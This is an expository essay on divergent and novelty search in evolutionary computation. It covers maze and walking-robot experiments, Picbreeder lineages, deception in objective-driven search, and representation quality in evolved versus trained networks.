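# Divergent search and open-ended exploration as an account of how intelligence discovers new things

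## Searching toward a target and searching without one

Divergent search is a way of looking for designs, solutions or ideas in which a candidate is kept because it differs from what the search has already found. In most computer science searches, by contrast, a programmer sets a goal, scores each candidate by how close it comes, and discards those that score badly. Divergent methods developed in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that borrows variation and selection from biology. Since 2008, researchers have tried them on mazes, walking robots, pictures, software bugs and, more recently, programs written by language models. Some of these researchers also make the much broader claim that evolution, technology and science reached their most impressive results without aiming at them. Others have argued that a machine would need the same unending inventiveness to keep discovering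 things beyond human knowledge.

### The parts of a search

Treating discovery as search means picturing every possible result as already existing in a collection, called the *search space*. For example, *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (Stanley and Lehman, 2015) describes painting a masterpiece as finding it within the set of all possible images. A search space is usually far too big to list. A black-and-white picture of only 20 by 20 dots has $2^{400}$ possible versions, a 121-digit number, and nearly all of them look like static. Any real search examines only a tiny part of its space, and search methods differ in how they choose that part.

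A *variation operator* makes new candidates from old ones by mutating them at random, splicing two together, or having a language model rewrite them. An *evaluator*, which may be a program, a model or a person, scores each candidate or just accepts or rejects it. A rule then determines which candidates the variation operator can use in the next round.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares several search methods on problems such as fitting 26 circles of any size into a square of side one, without overlap, to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. A candidate can be a list of centres and radii, or a program that computes one. A language model rewrites earlier programs, and a few lines of code check for overlaps and add up the radii. Good programs reach about 2.636. The sum of the radii is the *objective*, a score that measures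 how close a candidate comes to what the searcher wants. In evolutionary computation it is usually called fitness.

People choose the search space before the search begins, and that choice can matter more than the search method. On one problem in mathematical analysis, where the goal was to lower a bound, every method Gideoni and colleagues ran stopped at 0.3521. They then restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget.

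Evolutionary algorithms run these parts in a loop. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, used one to evolve controllers for a simulated robot in a maze. The search space consists of small neural networks that take in distance sensor readings and the goal's rough direction, and output commands to turn and drive. The algorithm starts with 250 simple networks and tests each one in the maze for 400 time steps. In the version with an objective, a network's score is $f = b - d$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the goal when time runs out and $b$ is a constant that keeps the score positive. The algorithm discards low scorers and uses high scorers as parents. Offspring inherit their parents' networks with small random changes to connection strengths and, occasionally, a new connection or artificial neuron. The loop repeats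 until a robot stops within five units of the goal or the algorithm has run 250,000 trials.

*Evolutionary Computing* notes that when selection is partly random, even weak candidates usually have some chance of leaving offspring. Eiben and Smith class the general form of the loop as a generate-and-test method and describe the fitness score as a heuristic estimate of quality. That estimate can be wrong, as in a maze where the only route that works first leads away from the goal, so the score falls while the robot makes progress. Researchers call this trap deception.

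### Keeping the better, keeping the different

The rule for which candidates survive determines what kind of search the loop performs. If candidates survive only by scoring better on a fixed objective, the search is *convergent*, and over the generations the population crowds into the best-scoring region found so far. A *divergent* search keeps candidates that differ from earlier finds, so the population spreads out. Lehman and Stanley switched from convergent to divergent search in their maze experiment by replacing the distance to the goal with a measure of how far a robot's stopping place was from those of other robots, past and present. They left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. A robot that ran into a wall no earlier robot had hit now scored well, even if that wall was far from the goal.

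Adding more goals does not make a search divergent. *Quality Diversity* (2016) discusses multi-objective optimisation, which an engineer might use to design bridges that are both light and strong. The method returns a set of best trade-offs rather than a single winner, but it still converges because it searches toward goals the user set beforehand.

In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) distinguish novelty from an objective in the usual sense, in reply to the possible objection that novelty is just one more objective. An objective marks out an area of the search space to head for, while novelty favours no area, because what counts as new changes with what the search has already found. That seems right, although someone still has to choose which differences count. For example, a measure that compares only where robots stop treats two robots as identical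 if they reach the same corner by different routes.

Divergent search helps only if odd finds become useful later. Suppose someone leaves a bowl of flour and water on a warm shelf for some days, and it turns sour and bubbly. A cook who judges every bowl by how much it resembles a good loaf throws it away, but one who keeps whatever came out differently saves some in a jar, makes a note, and one day kneads a spoonful into fresh dough, which rises. The sour paste was a *stepping stone*, an intermediate find from which small changes lead to a later discovery, whether or not the two look alike. The jars and notes are the *archive*, a store of past finds that the cook uses both to check whether a result is really new and to find something to start from. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) describe how an algorithm that breeds for walking speed might produce a precursor to wings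 and would discard it because it didn't increase speed.

Exploration in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, differs from divergent search because its purpose is to find more reward. For example, an agent that normally picks the action with the best expected reward may pick at random one time in twenty. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes exploration as learning how to increase expected reward in the future. If the random action brings no reward, then or later, training does not make the agent more likely to repeat it, whereas a divergent search would have stored the odd behaviour and branched from it. The distinction is not sharp, because some reinforcement learners receive a bonus for unfamiliar situations, and Hughes and colleagues say that open-ended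 search can be seen as "an ambitiously aggressive form of exploration".

Blind random sampling keeps no record of what it has already tried, so it can produce the same dull result a thousand times. To check that their method, which rewarded robots for stopping in new places, did more than this, Lehman and Stanley ran a control in which every robot received a random score. The networks still bred and mutated, but nothing guided the search. On the harder of two mazes, the control reached the goal in 4 of 40 runs, and their method reached it in 39. That gap is too large to be luck, although two mazes are a small sample of problems.

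### Where the idea came from

The idea of searching without a target comes from artificial life, where researchers build simulated worlds such as Tierra and Geb, fill them with self-copying programs or competing creatures, and hope that new forms will keep appearing, much as they do in biological evolution. According to Stanley and colleagues, the creatures might learn to chase each other or grow faster, but little else of interest happened. In 2008, Lehman and Stanley proposed rewarding novelty directly, without modelling nature, which made this kind of search applicable to ordinary engineering problems.

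Researchers have since used this vocabulary well beyond simulated creatures. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers still often frame open-ended discovery in terms of stepping stones. A survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), criticizes its field for treating the discovery of scientific ideas as a well-posed benchmark rather than a search that keeps expanding.

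### Three claims of rising strength

Advocates of divergent search make several different claims, and good evidence for one may be no evidence for another. Sorting them into a weak, a middle and a strong claim makes them easier to test, though the researchers do not sort them this way themselves.

The weak claim is that when an objective is deceptive, a search that keeps diverse intermediate discoveries beats one that selects for progress toward the objective, given the same budget. Lehman and Stanley (2011) defend this claim in *Abandoning Objectives*, but say they offer a wider set of tools, not a "silver bullet". Experiments can test the claim fairly directly. They would support it if divergent search did better on problems that its advocates did not pick, in trials that changed only the rule for which candidates survive, gave each method the same number of evaluations, and included a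 random control.

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm that follows the objective does not solve it in a reasonable time. Convergent search therefore fails on deceptive problems by definition. A fair comparison with divergent search has to identify deceptive problems by something other than that failure, or choose problems at random, as Lehman and Stanley did when they generated 360 mazes.

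The weak claim would be less convincing if simpler methods did just as well, and there is some evidence that they can. Gideoni and colleagues compared methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of 20 dollars per method for each problem. One of their baselines asks a language model for a batch of programs, then asks again with a few of the working programs in the prompt, chosen at random rather than for quality. On six of the nine problems, it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system that selects for a mix of quality and diversity. However, they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and they did not measure whether the nine objectives are deceptive. The result is therefore stronger evidence against elaborate search systems than against the weak claim.

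The middle claim is that people and algorithms seldom reach ambitious discoveries by aiming at them, because the stepping stones do not resemble the discoveries. This claim comes chiefly from Stanley and Lehman, who wrote in 2011 that most ambitious objectives they knew of "do not illuminate a path to themselves" and that humans bear little resemblance to their flatworm ancestors. Their book applies the idea to schools and science funding.

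The account makes one claim about causes and another about frequency. Testing the causal claim requires complete ancestries of real discoveries. Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, preserved such ancestries, and Lehman and Stanley report that the close ancestors of its recognisable cars and butterflies mostly looked like something else. Woolley and Stanley, in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, reran the search with finished pictures as targets to test whether setting an objective beforehand hinders it. Lehman and Stanley report that the same algorithm could not effectively breed the pictures again. Ancestors that resembled their descendants, or successful reruns, would have been evidence against the causal claim.

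Frequency is much harder to establish. A proper count would include failures and successes among both planned and unplanned projects. It would also have to define "ambitious" in advance, or a defender could call any goal modest after someone reached it by aiming for it. A long list of great discoveries that people named beforehand and reached by roughly the route they had planned would count heavily against the middle claim. Even if that claim were true, it would not make divergent search a reliable way to reach one particular ambitious goal. Of Lehman and Stanley's 360 mazes, hardly any with a shortest route of more than 80 squares were solved reliably by any method, including theirs.

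Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind make the strong claim that an intelligence must be open-ended to keep discovering things beyond human knowledge. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. They reason that a model of a fixed dataset can surprise an observer only until the observer has learned what the dataset contains, so a superhuman system would have to create, refute and refine its own knowledge against some source of evidence.

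Read one way, this claim is true by definition, because anything that keeps making discoveries that are new to people, and that people can learn from, counts as open-ended. Evidence can only test the part about the process. A model that learned once from a fixed body of human data and then kept making discoveries without further learning would count against it. A system that stopped making discoveries on a fixed set of tasks, then resumed once the process could create new tasks, would support it. Hughes and colleagues give an example of the slowdown in AdA, an agent that trained on some 25 billion variants of simulated tasks and whose novelty began to level off after about a month. They attribute this partly to the limits of the task space and partly to the size of the agent's network, so the example does not isolate the cause.

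A system can be open-ended without using divergent search. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, as open-ended within that game, although its training had a single fixed objective, winning. The strong claim could therefore be true even if the weak and middle claims were both false, and it would take a further argument to show that advanced intelligence needs divergent search.

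## How a distant goal can mislead a search

The trap called deception doesn't need a maze. A line of nine positions is enough to set it:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

A hill climber, the simplest kind of convergent search, starts at position 3. It looks one step to either side and moves only if the score improves. Position 4 scores 5, so it moves there, then stops because the neighbours of position 4 score only 4 and 2. It never reaches position 8, which scores 10, because it would first have to cross positions 5, 6 and 7, which score 2, 1 and 3. Position 4 is a *local optimum*, a candidate that scores higher than everything within one move. *Deception* occurs when following improvements leads to a local optimum and away from the best solution. On this line, a climber that starts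 anywhere from 0 to 5 ends up at 4, while one that starts at 6 and takes the better of its two neighbours reaches 8.

If the climber can also jump four positions, it can get from 4 to 8 in a single move, even though the scores haven't changed. Deception therefore depends on the variation operator as well as the objective, so it makes little sense to call a problem deceptive without saying what moves the search can make.

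Long jumps don't solve the problem in general. A black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots offers 400 ways to flip one dot but about 1.05 billion ways to flip four, so a useful long jump is much harder to find. Keeping everything new isn't enough by itself either. A search that stored every position it visited and branched from all of them would reach position 8 by visiting the entire line, and no search can visit all $2^{400}$ pictures. Something has to pick out the differences worth keeping, and on the website Picbreeder, people did this.

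### Breeding pictures without a plan

Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016. Visitors chose from 15 pictures at a time, and the software mutated their choices, or crossed them if there were several, to make the next 15. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and anyone else could start a new branch from them. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a rebuilt version of the site with vision-language models in place of people. The work drew on a record of 9,758 published pictures and their ancestry.

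A small neural network draws each picture. For every point, it takes in the coordinates and the distance from the centre, and outputs the brightness (and the colour, in colour pictures). Each unit in the network computes a simple function. A sine makes a pattern repeat, and a bell curve makes it symmetric because the curve has the same value on both sides of its middle. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with networks of one hidden unit and five connections, and adds more units and connections over the generations. Because a mutation changes a function rather than a single dot, one small change can alter the entire picture in an orderly way.

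Earle and colleagues reproduce one lineage in which the published pictures go from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car. Woolley and Stanley trace a picture known as the Skull through 74 generations, and its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. They also report that setting out to breed a picture of a flower or a butterfly was futile in practice, while novices with no plan often found an appealing picture within 10 to 30 generations. That comparison isn't quite fair, since there are far more appealing pictures than pictures of flowers or butterflies.

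### Turning finds into targets

When Woolley and Stanley reran the search with finished pictures as targets, they put a formula in the visitor's place. They chose six pictures and ran NEAT 20 times toward each, with the site's own mutation code. The formula compares a candidate with the target on the brightness of every point in a grid of 128 by 128, and on the change in brightness between adjacent points. If $c_i$ and $t_i$ are the candidate's and the target's values for feature $i$, the score is

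$$f = 1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-e^{-5|c_i-t_i|}\right)\right)^2 .$$

A perfect copy scores 1, and a run counted as a success if it scored above 0.75, a threshold Woolley and Stanley checked by looking at the pictures. Each run could try up to 4.5 million pictures, with 150 per generation for up to 30,000 generations. The Skull's own line of descent on Picbreeder took about 1,100 pictures, at 15 per generation.

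| Target | Successful runs (of 20) | Generations on Picbreeder | Functions and connections, original | Functions and connections, copies (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 6 and 5 | 19.5 and 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 7 and 7 | 20.3 and 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 10 and 16 | 18 and 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | 9 and 12 | none |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | 25 and 75 | none |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | 23 and 57 | none |

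Even the successful searches were slow. The Crescent took 12 generations on the site but 3,500 on average as a target, and the copies needed networks about three times as large. Woolley and Stanley's explanation is that the score rewards any small patch that looks more like the target, so the network grows piece by piece and never develops an organising principle such as symmetry. In the one run that found the Eye again, after 4,840 generations, the intermediate pictures looked like an eye, whereas the early pictures in the original lineage looked nothing like one.

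The design rules out the objection that NEAT or its networks are incapable of drawing the Skull, because they had already drawn it. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of likeness would have done worse than their formula, because it would have penalised the crescent and the doughnut more heavily.

But their own table suggests that ancestors that look unlike the target are only part of the trouble. The Simple target came from the very first generation, so it had no ancestors, yet 6 of 20 runs failed to match it. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the right wiring, leaving the algorithm only five connection strengths to tune, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations. Growing the wiring while matching the picture therefore seems to have been hard in itself. The Warp is also hard to explain, because it is a smaller network than the Eye and took fewer generations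 to find, yet no run matched it.

Replacing the visitor with a formula also changed two things at once, adding a target and removing human taste. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to re-evolve the Skull from scratch. That would suggest that the target caused the failure, but they base the claim on experience with the site, not on a measured result.

A search with a target can also keep candidates that don't resemble it. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) asked whether quality diversity, which keeps the best candidate of each of many kinds, produces better stepping stones toward Picbreeder images than climbing does. In a summary of this line of work, Earle and colleagues write that evolution toward a single objective fails on these targets and that adding quality diversity helps. This supports the weak claim but fits less well with the middle claim,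 which blames the aiming itself, because the search here has its target from the start. The harm would then come more from discarding candidates that don't match the target than from having one.

### The same skull with different insides

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the Skull with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each connection strength would reduce the error, then makes all the changes together. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without altering what it computes, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it to match the picture. After 100,000 steps, the copy looked identical. The method also worked for a butterfly and an apple, and on networks built from more conventional units.

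So a picture that NEAT could not reach as a target is easy to reach with a different method, much as position 8 was easy for a climber that could jump. The wiring also mattered, since all three attempts at gradient descent on the Skull's original irregular wiring got stuck in local optima. These results make it hard to treat Woolley and Stanley's failures as evidence about targets in general.

Kumar and colleagues think the easy success hides a problem in how the network represents the picture. Because the network's only input is a position in the picture, they could draw each hidden unit's output as a picture too. In the evolved Skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and lasts, and distinct units correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output and in none of the twelve layers before it, and the hidden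 units show irregular patches that look little like a skull. When they changed one connection strength at a time, some changes to the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, while changes to the copy only distorted the skull.

They call the copy's organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts of the network compute what one part could compute for the whole picture, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should vary independently. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. They hypothesise that training toward one fixed objective tends to produce the fractured kind. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the difference in causal terms: two representations can match on everything an observer sees but still differ once someone intervenes.

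The hypothesis also covers large language models, but the evidence there is thinner than for small pictures. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong three times out of three, which fits the idea that it used separate adding procedures for different objects. GPT-4 got such sums right. Kumar and colleagues allow that it may have a unified procedure, or may still have fractured ones that cover more cases. Since the hypothesis is compatible with both GPT-3's failure and GPT-4's success, these sums aren't much of a test of it. Kumar and colleagues present their work as a position paper meant to start a discussion.

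One objection is that looking at single units could be misleading, because a trained network may well represent symmetry tidily in combinations of units. Kumar and colleagues therefore re-plotted the copy along its principal components, the combinations that account for most of the variation, and the result was only slightly tidier. When they changed connection strengths in random combinations, the evolved skull still varied sensibly and the copy still became distorted, so the objection seems unlikely to hold for these pictures.

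Researchers outside the original group have argued that gradient descent can produce some of this order if the architecture is right. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring pattern of a Picbreeder network, set its connection strengths to random values and retrained it. Many of the resulting internal features were symmetric. They also trained a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer. This cut one network from 5,477 connections to 343 and made its features clearer and more symmetric. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of connections did not have this effect.

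To measure this, Do and colleagues altered each connection strength in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the share of connections for which it did. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell when they added or removed layers. The measure is crude, since a connection that does nothing also raises the score. None of their training runs fully recovered the order of the evolved originals.

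The reply that weighs most comes partly from the hypothesis's own authors. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a group that includes Lehman and Stanley, add a second network during training. It tries to squeeze each hidden unit's picture, 65,536 points, through a layer of only two units and then rebuild it. The main network has to match the butterfly and also keep its hidden pictures easy to rebuild:

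$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the error on the butterfly, $L_{\text{aux}}$ is the rebuilding error, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the rebuilding error. $\lambda$ stays at zero for the first 1,000 steps, so that the main network can start learning the picture, and then rises to 0.1. The hidden pictures came out visibly more regular. In a separate test on division in modular arithmetic, a language-model-style network trained with a related version of this added error term went from fitting its training examples to solving unseen ones in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps, though each step takes more computation because there is a second network to train.

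The order in the evolved networks may therefore not require open-ended search. Sheppard and colleagues note that the earlier work hinted that such a search might be necessary, while their own results suggest that a well-chosen penalty could produce that order. Picbreeder would then matter as the place where people noticed what a well-organised network looks like. It is also unclear which part of Picbreeder produced the order. The site had no common target, but it also had human selectors and networks that started small, and Kumar and colleagues concede that nobody yet understands how much the networks' gradual growth contributed.

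There is some evidence that this order is useful. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained networks on one part of their input and measured how much this damaged their performance on the rest. Suppose a network computes $y = |x|$ and stores the slope of both arms in a single connection. Retraining it on positive $x$ with a slightly steeper slope steepens the left arm too, and training it back restores both. A conventionally trained network doesn't link the arms this way, so the left one drifts. In this task and in one with Picbreeder pictures, the well-organised networks forgot substantially less. The benefit holds only for changes that suit the network's organisation, and even with a change of slope it is lost if the step is too large.

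### From pictures to ambitious goals

The middle claim generalises from cases like the Skull to ambitious goals of every sort. As an argument it runs roughly like this:

- A search that aims at an objective keeps the candidates that come closest to it.
- The stepping stones to an ambitious objective mostly do not come close to it.
- Nobody can tell in advance which candidates those stepping stones are, so nobody can reward them separately.
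- Therefore a search that aims at an ambitious objective usually throws away what it needs, and seldom arrives.

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that generates its own training problems. It states the middle two premises in nearly these words: stepping stones may not look more and more like the final solution, and nobody knows them ahead of time.

The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands, because one successful route through unlikely ancestors doesn't show that every route must pass through them. One of Woolley and Stanley's runs reached the Eye through pictures that looked increasingly like an eye, though slowly and with an unnecessarily large network, and gradient descent reached the Skull by reducing the error directly. The argument needs a further premise, that no feasible route exists along which the score keeps improving. That premise has to be shown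 for each kind of problem and each set of moves.

How closely the stepping stones resemble the goal also depends on who compares them and on which features. A doughnut is nothing like a skull when the two are compared point by point. But Kumar and colleagues note that the Skull's lineage acquired left-right symmetry between generations 20 and 36, and then a face-like arrangement of eyes and mouth, before any image in it looked like a skull. A score that counted symmetry first and facial features second would have favoured those ancestors. Woolley and Stanley go too far when they say that no image comparison could reward the stepping stones, but they can fairly say that nobody would have known to choose that score without having seen the lineage.

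Woolley and Stanley expect the gap between looking closer to a goal and getting closer to it to widen as goals become more ambitious, and they grant that the simplest targets were within reach. Exempting modest goals is sensible, since engineers meet ordinary targets all the time, but the claim then needs a measure of ambition fixed in advance, and these experiments don't supply one. Network size isn't a suitable measure, because the Warp's network is smaller than the Eye's and no run reached the Warp. Difficulty for a given method isn't suitable either, because the Skull would then count as an ambitious goal for NEAT but a modest one once Kumar and colleagues switched to gradient descent, and the claim would mean only that searches seldom reach what is hard for them to reach.

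One way to avoid deception is a curriculum, a series of intermediate goals. On the nine-position line, someone could ask the climber to reach position 5, then 6, 7 and 8, and score it each time by its distance from the current goal. This removes the trap at position 4. Researchers in evolutionary computation have long used this method, which they call incremental evolution. But whoever chooses the goals must already know the route or guess it well. School curricula work because other people have already made the discoveries in them. Kumar and colleagues doubt that people could order everything a large model has to learn, and ask, for example, whether toasters should come before ovens.

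Theory can often supply part of the route to a goal nobody has reached. Someone who wants an image of a skull, and knows that faces are symmetric, can select for symmetry first without having seen the lineage that led to one. The premise that nobody can identify the stepping stones in advance is therefore too strong for many goals. It is most plausible when there is no theory of the goal at all.

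Another weakness of the evidence from lineages is that it is gathered by working backwards from successes. Someone notices a skull among thousands of published pictures, traces its ancestors, and finds that they didn't look like skulls. But in NEAT every lineage starts from a network with one hidden unit, which is too simple to draw anything like a skull, so the first ancestors of any elaborate picture can't look like it. The tracing also leaves out the crescents and doughnuts that had no notable descendants.

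Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this when they consider the objection that NEAT found the Skull only once. They answer that the result to explain is Picbreeder's steady supply of interesting pictures, the car, the dolphin and the penguin as much as the Skull. That fairly describes what the site did well, but it also means the two searches are judged by different tests. The search with a target has to produce one picture named beforehand, while the search without one gets credit for any picture that people later find interesting. Nobody asked whether the visitors would have bred the Skull again if they had started over.

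A better test would be to start with all the pictures that visitors had published by some date, measure how much each one resembles a car or a skull that appeared later, and check whether the closer ones led to it more often than the rest. The 9,758 recorded ancestries are enough to try this. The premise about stepping stones would have support beyond a few striking ancestries if resemblance didn't predict which pictures led to the later one, but it would fail in the setting that inspired it if resemblance predicted this well.

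## Novelty search, which rewards behaviour not seen before

On Picbreeder, visitors chose which odd pictures to breed. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley tried in their mazes, makes that choice with a formula. The formula measures how different two candidates are by comparing what they do, ignoring their wiring. The experimenter first picks a few measurable features, such as where a robot stops. A candidate's values on those features are its *behaviour descriptor*, and the set of all possible descriptors is the *behaviour space*.

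Each generation repeats five steps:

1. Run every candidate and record its behaviour descriptor.
2. Measure the distance from that descriptor to those of the other candidates in the current population and the archive.
3. Average the distances to the $k$ nearest ones. This average is the candidate's novelty.
4. Use the candidates with the highest novelty as parents of the next generation.
5. Add some of the candidates to the archive.

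In symbols, the novelty of a candidate $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}\big(b(x),\,b(\mu_i)\big)$$

where $b(x)$ is the descriptor of $x$, $\mu_i$ is its $i$-th nearest neighbour, and dist is whatever measure of distance suits the problem. Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15 and archive every candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold. Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, describe a threshold that rises when too many candidates get in and falls when too few do.

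On the nine-position line, the hill climber got stuck at position 4. Suppose novelty search uses the position itself as the descriptor, $k$ is 2, and the archive holds positions 3 and 4. For simplicity, this example leaves out the current population. A candidate at 5 is 1 away from position 4 and 2 away from position 3, so its novelty is $(1+2)/2 = 1.5$. A candidate at 3 is 0 away from position 3 and 1 away from position 4, so its novelty is 0.5. The search therefore moves to position 5, into the valley that stopped the climber. Once 5 is in the archive, position 6 gets 1.5, then 7, then 8. But position 2 also gets 1.5 at the start, so the search spreads away from the summit as readily as toward it.

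On this line, novelty search is only a roundabout way of visiting every position. It becomes worthwhile when many candidates behave alike. NEAT can build an unlimited number of networks, but a robot in a walled maze can stop in only a limited number of noticeably different places. Lehman and Stanley give this as the main reason why the method doesn't amount to trying everything. They add that NEAT starts with small networks, so simple behaviours come first, and after those run out, doing something new usually takes a more complex network.

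### Mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on each of their two mazes, using the coordinates where the robot stopped as the descriptor. On the medium maze, novelty search and selection by distance to the goal both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took 18,274 trials on average, compared with 56,334 for selection by distance. Random selection succeeded in 21 runs. On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs, which took 35,109 trials on average. Selection by distance did no better there than random selection, succeeding in only 3 runs (4 according to another passage of the paper) against 4 for random selection.

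This is good evidence for the weak claim, since only the scoring rule changed. A simple lack of variety can't explain the failure either, because NEAT already protects unusual networks from competition with the rest of the population. But the objective was crude, since it measured the straight-line distance to the goal and ignored the walls. A score based on the length of the remaining route would have improved all the way to the goal, but computing it takes a map of the maze. The experiment therefore compares novelty with an objective that someone without a map might reasonably choose, which is weaker than the best possible objective.

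For a harder test, Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot whose only sensors were contact sensors, one on each foot. A trial lasted 15 simulated seconds or until the robot fell. The objective was the squared distance travelled. The descriptor recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass at one-second intervals, so two gaits could count as different even if they ended in the same spot. Across 50 runs per method, robots evolved with novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for those evolved with the objective. The best gait from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the objective covered 6.8. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, whereas more than 40% of the objective runs settled on a gait of fewer than four steps.

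I would trust this result less than the maze result if the two conflicted.

There was no random control, and the novelty runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.57 metres. The descriptor may also have favoured walking. Lehman and Stanley squared each displacement to match the objective, so going from 4 metres to 5 changes the descriptor by 9, while going from 0 to 1 changes it by 1. A robot that walks unusually far therefore scores as much more novel than one that falls in an unusual way near the start, so the descriptor includes part of the objective.

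In both experiments, novelty search found smaller networks than objective-based search did, with about 25 connections compared with 67 in the medium maze, and 88 compared with 273 in the walking robot. The difference in the maze may only reflect the length of the runs, since NEAT keeps adding connections and objective-based search took three times as many trials.

Novelty search has shown the same advantage with other algorithms. Lehman and Stanley report that Jean-Baptiste Mouret reproduced the maze result in 2009 with an evolutionary algorithm that lacked NEAT's protection for unusual networks and didn't start from small ones. They also found that novelty search beat objective-based search when they evolved programs instead of networks, both in a variant of the maze and on a standard benchmark, steering an artificial ant.

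In *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) measured how varied the behaviour of the surviving candidates' offspring could be. They divided a maze into 2,500 cells, made 5,000 mutated offspring of each candidate, and counted the cells where those offspring stopped. Under novelty search, the offspring spread widely and evenly, and they kept doing so long after the search had reached the maze's outer limits. The researchers proposed that an area becomes less novel as candidates crowd into it, which favours lineages whose offspring easily reach other areas.

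### Which differences count

A badly chosen descriptor can make novelty useless. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of a maze robot described only by the direction it faces at the end. It could produce every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, without exploring the maze. Whoever picks the descriptor therefore has to know something about the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) treats this as a general weakness, since the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on the practitioner's beliefs.

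To see how much the choice matters, Lehman and Stanley reran the hard maze with other descriptors:

| Descriptor | Result on the hard maze |
|---|---|
| Stopping place | 39 of 40 runs succeeded, after 35,109 trials on average |
| 200 positions along the route (400 numbers) | No significant loss |
| Square of a 4 by 4 grid in which the robot stopped | Success after 117,107 trials on average, counting restarts |
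| Distance from the goal | 11 of 40 runs succeeded |

Blurring the robot's stopping place did surprisingly little harm, and grids finer than 4 by 4 made hardly any difference. Describing robots by their distance from the goal worked much worse, because it treats robots in different parts of the maze as the same. The same problem arises on the nine-position line if the descriptor is the score. Positions 2 and 7 both score 3, so after a visit to 2, position 7 looks like a repeat, although only 7 is next to the summit.

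Kistemaker and Whiteson isolated this effect in a simpler setting. Each candidate was a set of four points on a 100 by 100 grid, all starting in one corner. The goal was to get the first point into the opposite corner, and the other three did not affect success. Novelty search needed 63,440 trials on average when the descriptor included only the first point, but when it included all four, 29 of 70 runs failed to reach the goal within two million trials.

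They then made the behaviour space smaller by folding the grid in half. Folding it along the diagonal from start to goal merges pairs of positions that are equally far from the goal, and the average fell to 27,427 trials. Folding it along the other diagonal leaves a space of the same size, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded. That fold puts the goal on top of the start, so a candidate that reaches the goal looks as if it had never moved.

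Kistemaker and Whiteson argue that the important property of a candidate is its potential, which they define as the probability that its descendants will reach a given fitness after a given number of mutations. A good descriptor merges candidates with similar potential and separates those whose potential differs. This criterion can't be used in practice to construct a descriptor, because calculating every candidate's potential requires knowing every candidate's fitness, which would make the search unnecessary. They call it an irony that a method meant to work independently of fitness relies on prior knowledge so closely connected to it.

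Novelty search still has one advantage over a curriculum of intermediate goals, because the designer needs to know much less. The designer has to know which features affect success, but not how they affect it. In a maze, for example, the designer needs to know that the stopping place matters, but not which stopping places lead to the goal.

Kistemaker and Whiteson also offer an explanation for why the 400-number descriptor did no harm. A robot's positions at successive moments depend heavily on one another, so recording more of them may add few distinct behaviours. They compared a descriptor of eight positions with one of only the last position. The two did equally well in the hard maze, where the positions were strongly correlated, and the shorter one did better in the medium maze, where the correlation was weaker. A third, star-shaped maze went against their prediction. Its correlation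 was only slightly higher than the medium maze's, but the longer descriptor did substantially better. They suspect that many robots got stuck in its narrow corridors, where the final position hid differences that mattered for their offspring.

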